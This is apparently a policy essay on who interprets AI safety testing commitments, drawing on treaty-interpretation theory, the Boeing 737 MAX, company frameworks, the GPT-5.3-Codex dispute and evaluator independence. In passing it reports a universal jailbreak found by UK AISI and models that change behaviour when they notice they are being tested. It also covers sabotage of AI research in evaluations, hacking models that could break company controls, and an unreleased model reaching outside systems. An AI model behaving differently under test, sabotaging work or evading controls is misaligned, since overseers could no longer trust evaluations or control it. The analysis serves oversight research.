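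By July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its next index, five companies, including xAI and Meta, had fuller safety frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

### A reporting standard, applied to Grok 4.5

A long system card can still leave out what readers need to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed with advice from 23 experts. The criteria cover six areas: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, how well the model did, how well people or other comparisons did, and how the company interpreted the results. A report gets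 1 point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and 0 for missing it. Only information in the report itself counts, so that readers don't have to look elsewhere.

The virology entry in the Grok 4.5 card is a convenient example because it is very short. It explains that the Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and gives a score of 65.5%. Elsewhere in the card, SpaceXAI describes the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". The table scores this entry against eight of the STREAM criteria. These scores are rough, and another grader might differ by half a point on some criteria.

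| Criterion | What the card contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The skill tested, but no particular weapon or route to one | 0 |
| Which results would rule the danger in or out | "Sub-threshold", but no threshold | 0.5 |
| Example question and answer | None | 0 |
| Number of questions | None | 0 |
| Exact version tested | The final deployed checkpoint | 1 |
| Safeguards and elicitation | No safeguards in place; nothing about elicitation | 0.5 |
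| Uncertainty and number of runs | None | 0 |
| Human baseline, or a reason for not having one | None | 0 |
| Total | | 2 out of 8 |

SpaceXAI's card is also unclear on two of the criteria, the version tested and its safeguards. SpaceXAI reports testing the final deployed checkpoint "without any safeguards", but the card lists safety training as a safeguard, and safety training is part of the weights. Either SpaceXAI tested a different checkpoint or the model still had its trained refusals, in which case the 65.5% result may understate what the model knows.

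The missing threshold matters most. Meta's Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the same virology test, and Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out a "high risk" before safeguards. Grok 4.5 scored about 16 percentage points higher, but SpaceXAI concluded that the risk was below its threshold. Grok also scored slightly higher on two sets of questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and almost the same on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

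There may be a good explanation, since Meta also used other tests, including some on the specific obstacles to making a weapon. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) also points out that companies often run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. But a reader can't tell whether Grok is less dangerous than Muse Spark or whether SpaceXAI tolerates more risk.

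Most of the gaps would take a sentence or two to fill. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers, a fictional company registers its threshold with an outside body before the test. A score below 60%, the level of a student with no specialist training, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill. A higher score would require more testing. Because the threshold is registered in advance, anyone could check whether the company kept to its plan.

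STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test, although a clear description makes it much easier for others to notice that the test is useless. Version 1 also isn't enough for reporting on human trials or red-teaming, which often provide better evidence about weapons than benchmarks do.

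### When secrecy is justified

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker. A full transcript of a model explaining how to modify a virus is dangerous even in a safety report. McCaslin and colleagues redact the names and steps but leave enough to show how hard the question is. Where even that would reveal too much, the company can give the information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is better than trusting only the company selling the model.

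Published questions also stop being useful tests. Meta found that Muse Spark often remarked that it was being tested during public tests, but almost never during Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities. There was evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and those 3 mostly used public materials. This is a good reason to keep most questions private, but not to withhold the number of questions, the scoring method or the result. A company can also publish one typical question and then stop using it.

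Companies' third worry is that disclosure will reveal trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint). California replied that the law doesn't require companies to reveal trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

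The trade-secret argument is much weaker for test results than for training data. Knowing that a company's model got 65.5% on a virology test doesn't help a rival build a better model. A detailed account of how the company elicited that score might help. But SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, and McCaslin and colleagues removed criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive.

The lawsuit could nevertheless affect safety reports, because xAI also argues that forcing it to publish the summaries violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the courts review such requirements. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. If the appeals court applies the strictest standard and strikes the law down, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois could be vulnerable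 too. A lawyer who helped write a brief against xAI's suit expects California to win. If it loses, the timing and content of safety reports in the United States could again depend largely on companies' voluntary promises.

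## What gives anyone the authority to say what a norm requires?

When an American appeals court rules on xAI's lawsuit, both xAI and California will have to follow the ruling, even if one of them thinks it is wrong. No judge has that authority over the Seoul commitments, so if a company and a government disagree about what "deploying" means, each can go on using its own definition.

They lack someone with interpretive authority, the standing to say what a shared rule requires and have others accept the answer as settling the matter. Scholars of international law have worked on this problem for decades, because governments that disagree about a treaty often have no court that can decide between them. These scholars use "norm" for any shared standard of how members of a group ought to behave, whether or not it is a law.

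### Why parties who mean to comply still disagree

In *On Compliance*, Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, though they admit that nobody can prove this. If the assumption is roughly right, many apparent violations need an explanation other than bad faith. One explanation they offer is ambiguous wording. Drafters can't foresee every situation, and they sometimes cover up a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read its own way.

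Adding detail to a norm helps only up to a point. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests ran to two or three pages, while the later START treaty on strategic weapons was the size of a telephone book. A long list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing is allowed, and only a few specialists can follow a rulebook as long as START.

Without a judge, the parties have to settle what a norm means by arguing, often in public. One of them acts, another objects, and the first gives its reasons. Failing to object can also affect how a norm is understood. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at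 Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

This kind of argument works badly when one side can't see what the other is doing. In the 1980s a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked each planned test of a space-based missile defence against detailed internal rules for complying with the same treaty. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, so no Soviet lawyer had seen or agreed to them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests if outsiders couldn't observe the features that made them lawful.

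Thomas Franck, another international lawyer, put more weight on the wording. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" on governments that regard it as legitimate. One source of legitimacy, in his account, is determinacy, or how clear the rule's requirements are. A party that breaks a clear rule struggles to find a credible excuse. Franck also recognised that simple, clear rules can produce absurd results, and that a vaguer rule can work if a trusted body applies it.

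Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to minimise ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new technologies. The Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons has only about 350 words, yet governments kept interpreting it broadly through five decades of technical change. This suggests that rules for testing AI models should be exact about when a company must publish its results, since the meaning of a date won't change with the next model. Rules on testing methods should probably be looser, provided that somebody trusted can judge whether a new method is good enough.

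### How an interpretation becomes a habit

An argument about what a norm means changes little unless the losing side changes its behavior. Harold Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, describes how this can happen. Someone, often a private campaigner, brings a dispute with a government before a body that can declare what a norm requires (interaction). That body says how the norm applies to the case (interpretation). The government then writes the answer into its own laws and procedures (internalization), until officials follow it without deciding each time whether it is worthwhile. Koh calls this last stage obedience, as distinct from mere compliance, such as a driver slowing down at the sight of a police car.

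Koh's example is torture. In 1980 an American court allowed the victims of a Paraguayan official to sue him in the United States, and other courts followed. Congress cited those rulings when it passed a law on torture in 1992, and the law helped persuade reluctant officials to accept ratification of the United Nations convention against torture.

Koh admits that the process is unreliable. He and his students also sued to stop the United States from returning Haitian refugees intercepted at sea, and lost in the Supreme Court. Several international bodies condemned the policy, and the government changed it in 1994. But African-American groups and members of Congress had also pressed for the change, so it is hard to tell how much the legal interpretation contributed. Koh's sequence is more useful for describing how a norm spread than for predicting which norms will spread.

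#### Whose arguments count

Legal arguments persuade only people who share some idea of what a good argument looks like. Ian Johnstone (1991), in *Treaty Interpretation*, borrowed the term "interpretive community" from the literary theorist Stanley Fish for such a group. He distinguished a narrow community, the officials who negotiate and carry out a treaty, from a broad one that includes other lawyers and experts in the field. Johnstone gave special attention to governments' legal advisers, who have to defend their government's reading to equally knowledgeable colleagues.

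These communities differ in power. A post in Opinio Juris' *Book Symposium* (2015) points out that judges at the International Court of Justice can issue binding decisions, while human rights activists, whose community is much easier to join, mostly can't. Government legal advisers can't bind anyone else either, but they have great influence because governments mostly interpret their own obligations.

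The political scientist Antje Wiener expects politicians, civil servants and lawyers from different traditions to contest the meaning of a norm even after they have all accepted it, because they bring different assumptions to the same words. She thinks this can make a norm more legitimate, since people have more reason to respect a meaning they helped to work out. But she expects it to do so only where the parties deal with one another in a shared setting over a long period.

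### Disputing a norm and disputing its application

Some arguments about norms damage them, while others don't. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that the effect depends on what is in dispute. They claim that disputes over application, in which everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there, usually make the norm more precise and can strengthen it. Disputes over validity, in which someone denies that the norm should bind anyone, tend in their view to weaken it over time.

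They illustrate the first half of the claim with the "responsibility to protect", which governments endorsed at the United Nations in 2005. Under this norm, other countries should step in when a state fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. After a tropical storm struck Myanmar and the military government refused foreign help, France's foreign minister wanted to apply the norm. Other governments rejected this, and the argument made it clear that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters, without anyone having to abandon it.

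The International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling, and within a few years, by the end of the 1980s, no country was whaling commercially. The argument later shifted from how the ban applied to whether it was justified at all, and support for the ban weakened.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the claim on six cases, including the ban on torture and the transatlantic slave trade. They found the same pattern, but concluded that disputes over application are harmless only if they don't become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers went on to attack a norm's validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more. Six cases can't rule out other causes, and Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and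 Erosion*, list rival explanations, including coercion, stigma and precedent.

The distinction is also easy to abuse, because a party can profess loyalty to a norm while interpreting it so narrowly that it requires nothing. When Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no model card yet because the release was "experimental", it was disputing how the norm applied. But if every developer called its first release experimental, the promise to test before deployment would have no practical effect. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat it as a sign of erosion when violations become widespread and the parties stop calling them violations.

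### Four sources of authority

The rules for interpreting treaties are elaborate, but they don't establish whose interpretation prevails. Zarbiyev (2023), in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?*, finds no legal instrument that assigns this authority. An international court stated in 1923 that it "belongs solely" to whoever has power to change or abolish the rule, though the case concerned a conference interpreting its own earlier decision. Zarbiyev prefers to treat authority as a matter of degree that depends on how compelling others find an interpretation.

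Taken together, these theories suggest four reasons why one party's answer might prevail.

- **Legal mandate.** A law or agreement gives a body the power to decide. Members of the International Monetary Fund gave its governing board the power to interpret their agreement, and the board used it to settle whether the Fund could attach economic conditions to its lending.
- **Expertise.** People follow an answer because those who gave it know the subject. Johnstone's broad community has influence of this kind.
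- **Control of access.** Whoever holds the evidence decides who can check a claim against it, as the Defense Department did with its secret rules.
- **Acceptance by those bound.** The parties follow an answer because they regard it as legitimate, which is what Franck meant by compliance pull and Koh by obedience.

Unlike the other sources of authority, control of access makes it hard to challenge an answer about what a norm requires, but gives nobody a reason to believe that answer.

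Even an official body's claim to authority can fail if others don't accept it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee once drafted a statement that its views in individual cases were legally binding. Several governments objected, the United States called it an "extraordinary assertion of authority", and the committee dropped it. The British government had a similar problem when it insisted that AI companies had promised it access at Bletchley. It had no law to cite, and most of the companies didn't act as if they agreed.

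### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a good field for testing this list because its rules are old and detailed, and manufacturers help to judge their own aircraft. American law makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for certifying that a new aircraft is safe, but lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

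Although the FAA had the legal mandate throughout, most of the expertise was at Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

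Boeing controlled much of the information too. During development it raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need.

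The last thing to fail was foreign regulators' acceptance of the FAA's judgement. They usually rely heavily on its certification of American aircraft. But the day after the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still calling it airworthy. The European Union followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA's legal powers hadn't changed that week, but other regulators had stopped deferring to it. European officials then did their own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA had.

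The case shows that a legal mandate can give a regulator almost no real authority if the regulator depends on the company it regulates for knowledge. It also shows that an authoritative answer can be wrong. According to the House transportation committee's final report in September 2020, both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence against the certification system.

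There is still a serious case for delegation. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and American airlines became very safe while it was delegating much of this work. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective and should keep delegation. Congress kept it, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These changes gave the FAA more access to manufacturers' staff and information, while most of the expertise stayed with the manufacturers.

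The 737 MAX is a single case, studied because its certification failed, so it can't show how often such arrangements fail. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident records and compulsory certification. A government that depends on voluntary access to AI models starts from a weaker position than the FAA did.

### Do theories about treaties apply to companies?

Most of these theories concern governments that have signed treaties, while most of those that promised to test frontier models are companies. A government can't usually bind another government without its consent, but it can bind a company by passing a law. If a legislature can define "deployment" and fine anyone who ignores the definition, there seems to be little need for compliance pull or patient discussion.

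The assumption of good faith is also harder to extend to companies. One of Chayes and Chayes' main reasons for assuming good faith is that governments spend years negotiating treaties, which would make no sense unless they expected the treaties to constrain them. A company that signs a short list of voluntary promises at a summit has given much less evidence that it feels bound.

Yet private parties do shape the meaning of law. *Interpretive Entrepreneurs* (Durkee, 2021) describes businesses that develop the law by interpreting it, in fields from aircraft finance to space mining. Uber decided that taxi rules didn't cover it, launched, and became too popular for many American regulators to ban. It had less success in Europe, where the European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that it was a transport service and that countries could regulate it as one. A company's interpretation can therefore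 prevail for years if nobody with a mandate contradicts it. Koh's account also gives private actors a substantial role, such as the campaigners without any official position who started the drive for a treaty against landmines.

The objection doesn't affect the points about ambiguity, secrecy and the two kinds of dispute, because none of them depends on the parties being states. It does weaken the idea that the parties' own agreement settles what a norm requires. Lawyers traditionally held that if all the parties to a treaty agree on what it means, no other reading has any basis. Zarbiyev shows that this view has weakened even for treaties. It is weaker still for safety promises, because they exist mainly to protect people who never signed them. If every AI company agreed that one day of testing was enough, for example, their agreement would show only that one day was convenient for them.

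A law can bind a company without its consent, but it can't by itself supply what the company knows about its model. It also normally applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it. If two governments give the same company different definitions of adequate testing, no higher court can bind either government, which is the situation the treaty scholars describe.

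## How far do companies and independent evaluators set the meaning?

Where no government has defined adequate testing, the company that built the model decides what counts as adequate. It writes down which dangers it will test for, chooses which outsiders may examine the model, and can revise its terms later. Independent evaluators have less influence, but they can tell the public how little a test has shown.

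### Safety frameworks as interpretations

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. Each company writes its own rules into its framework, such as a maximum score on a named test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The company usually also decides how its rules apply to each new model.

Gallagher describes four such decisions in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that has accused several of these companies of breaking their promises.

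| Company | Its own rule | The case | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High hacking ability requires safeguards against misalignment | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Said the rule applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google | New tests after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Upgrade to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, February 2026 | Said the tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied |
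| xAI | No release if the model lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025, which scored 71.9% | Said the limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| Anthropic | Pause development if safeguards fall short of what the model's abilities require | Third version of its policy, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause |

xAI's reading is the hardest to defend. The rule was clear and only a week old, and dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding agent that works unsupervised than in a chatbot.

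Google first answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, but this didn't address its own rule, which concerns performance. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. If so, it may have followed its rule, but outsiders had no evidence beyond a spokesperson's statement.

Anthropic changed its rule openly, so nobody had to argue about what the old one meant. But shortly before SB 53 took effect, it had also published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, that document is binding but vague, and the company's more detailed policy is voluntary.

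### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

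Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The graders also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its competitors had already written. On governance, the hypothetical framework scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies have especially little excuse for not knowing how to do better there, because other industries have long known how to do internal audits.

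The scores measure written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but promises little will score badly. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Since each company decides what is appropriate, it can hardly break a promise worded this way.

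Under several frameworks, companies also measure risk against what competitors have done. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the company might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. There is a sensible reason for this, since withholding a model may protect nobody once a similarly dangerous one is available. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least cautious company sets the limit for all of them.

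### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a framework under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches the "High" level in hacking needs safeguards against criminals who might use it. It might also need safeguards against its own behaviour, because a model skilled at hacking could break through the controls of the company that runs it. When the framework came out in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that hacking was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

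OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but it had passed all three of the company's warning thresholds. The model completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

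OpenAI added safeguards against criminal use, but its protection against misalignment was weaker. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. Whether OpenAI had kept its promise therefore depended on whether the framework required such safeguards.

In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High hacking ability was enough to require these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, though it had no robust test for it.

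The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore possibly SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

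The critics seem to have the better case on the wording. The April 2025 commentary fits their reading and appeared ten months before the dispute. OpenAI's reading has a reasonable purpose, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme. But OpenAI did not publish that reading until it released the model that the reading exempted.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, though failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

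Whether OpenAI broke the law is unresolved because it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action has become public.

When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Like Anthropic, it now had one document for legal compliance and another for its wider promises. That could make it harder for a watchdog to bring a legal claim over a broken promise in the second document.

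OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems in the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's narrow reading of the framework's old text had prevailed because nobody with the power to overrule it had done so.

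### What an evaluator can do

Outside evaluators can't stop a release either. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 tries at each. Other red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks of one safeguard. OpenAI alone decided whether these were a reason to delay. It concluded that they weren't, given its other layers of protection, and it may have been right.

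An evaluator's main power is to limit what other people can conclude from its work. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and warned that this weakened any safety argument that relied on the model being incapable. It also noted that the test didn't show the model could escape detection, because Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, in short tasks in a sealed environment. These comments make it harder for OpenAI to reassure the public and for critics to exaggerate the danger.

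An evaluator can also decline to endorse a result, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, or accept a company's conclusion but find that its report doesn't sufficiently support it, as METR did with Anthropic in October 2026. Such statements are useful only if the company lets the evaluator publish them. When six Apollo staff worked inside OpenAI for four months, OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's paper on the project, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

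In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. The November pilot instead has "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September.

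Apollo was probably sensible to accept limited access. An evaluator that insists on full access may get none, and Apollo can at least tell readers what it wasn't allowed to see. The risk is that most people will remember only that outside experts were involved.

### Two accounts of a proper outside assessment

Evaluators and companies have each written down what outside assessment should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, produced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR has used the standard's checklist in at least two reports, one on frontier risk in May 2026 and one on Anthropic in November.

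The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, published its own report on third-party assessment in August 2025. According to the report, outsiders can run their own tests, lend a company expertise and staff, or confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning.

| | AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | Evaluators | Developers |
| Kind of document | Minimum conditions, with a checklist | Description of members' practices, expressly not a standard |
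| Time | At least 20 business days for many stages of work on a substantially new system | "At the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" |
| Independence | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest | Assessors should have "independence of judgment" |

A reader can use AEF-1 to judge whether an evaluation fell short. That would be very hard with the Frontier Model Forum's report, which recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and lets the developer decide when that is. The Forum also advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and insists that they complement internal work rather than replace it.

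Its caution is partly justified. Few organisations can do this work securely, methods differ, and a fixed procedure could waste scarce experts' time on low-risk models. But an evaluator often can't tell what information is necessary until it has seen more than the minimum, and under this approach the developer decides what is necessary first.

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles. Under these, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. The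 two sets of terms are compatible if evaluators may refuse a redaction request and say that they did.

### How independent are the evaluators?

AEF-1 has also drawn criticism for being too lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence appears to come from METR's own disclosures, but the checklist alone wouldn't have revealed the job talks.

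A second gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's rivals from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the developer itself from doing so. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the assessment. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced it.

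Strict exclusions could leave hardly anyone to do the testing, because many people learned how to test frontier models by working at the companies that build them. Longer disclosure periods would not require evaluators to give up any staff. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and evaluators could do the same.

Disclosure can't remove the most basic conflict of interest, which is that an evaluator needs the company to invite it back. Suppose an evaluator hopes to test four more models from the same company, and believes that a harsh report would reduce its chance of each invitation from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would then reduce its expected number of future evaluations by 1.2 (4 × 0.3). These numbers are invented, and a reputation for honesty could bring in other work. But an evaluator can feel this pressure even if the company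 never threatens it and none of the evaluator's staff own shares in the company.

Funding creates a similar problem. Philanthropists pay for much of this work, and a proposal in Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and insufficient. It recommends that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No single company could then punish a critic by withholding payment, though the companies together might still prefer to fund lenient evaluators.

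The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they select. This overlooks government testers but describes private evaluation fairly well. However, accreditation from a weak scheme could help a company defend itself without making its model any safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

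### Should companies interpret their own promises?

The best argument for letting companies interpret their own rules is that they know the most about their models and can act fastest. A legislature might need years to define long-range autonomy, and the definition could be out of date by the time it passed. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescribed technical standards a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to choose good ones.

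Companies have also applied their rules against their own commercial interests. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" without proof that it was. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company placed its new model at the "Critical" level for hacking, a first for any of its models, and accepted that this required stronger safeguards, although no outside body had ordered it to do so.

The case against comes partly from inside the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found a dangerous ability, it might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky sees this pressure as a reason to drop the binding commitments, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under it.

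Karnofsky's argument is worth considering, because a company with nothing to lose from a bad result may report it more honestly. But the looser policy reduces the pressure to misreport by removing the consequence of a bad result. Another remedy is to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company judge the result. That would also help a company that wants to be careful, provided that its competitors faced the same judge.

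*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence in December 2025 that outside checks covered whether companies followed their own frameworks. It proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could see confidential material and wouldn't depend on the managers launching the product, but they would still work for the company. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies it graded a zero on internal audit.

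Any audit also needs a standard demanding enough to be worth checking. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its legal compliance document, because the document requires so little. American financial reporting avoids this problem because companies can't write the rules for their own audits. A private non-profit board with technical expertise writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a similar division of roles for AI, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

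## How far do governments set the meaning?

Companies can interpret their own testing promises because those with the power to overrule them usually don't try. A government can overrule them if its laws allow it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, although it had published no testing standard that the models could have failed. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day.

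### What the American order leaves to the NSA

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on frontier models. It directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

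The order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next.

The order therefore sets a threshold for government attention but no standard for judging whether a model is safe. It doesn't specify what the government should test during its access period, which results would be alarming, or what a developer should do about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also doesn't limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint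 State* points out that a developer and the government could keep it there indefinitely.

Classifying the benchmarks keeps the questions out of training data and the hacking techniques away from attackers. But the government also decides how much of its assessments to share with developers and researchers, so outsiders can't check whether it has treated two competing models alike.

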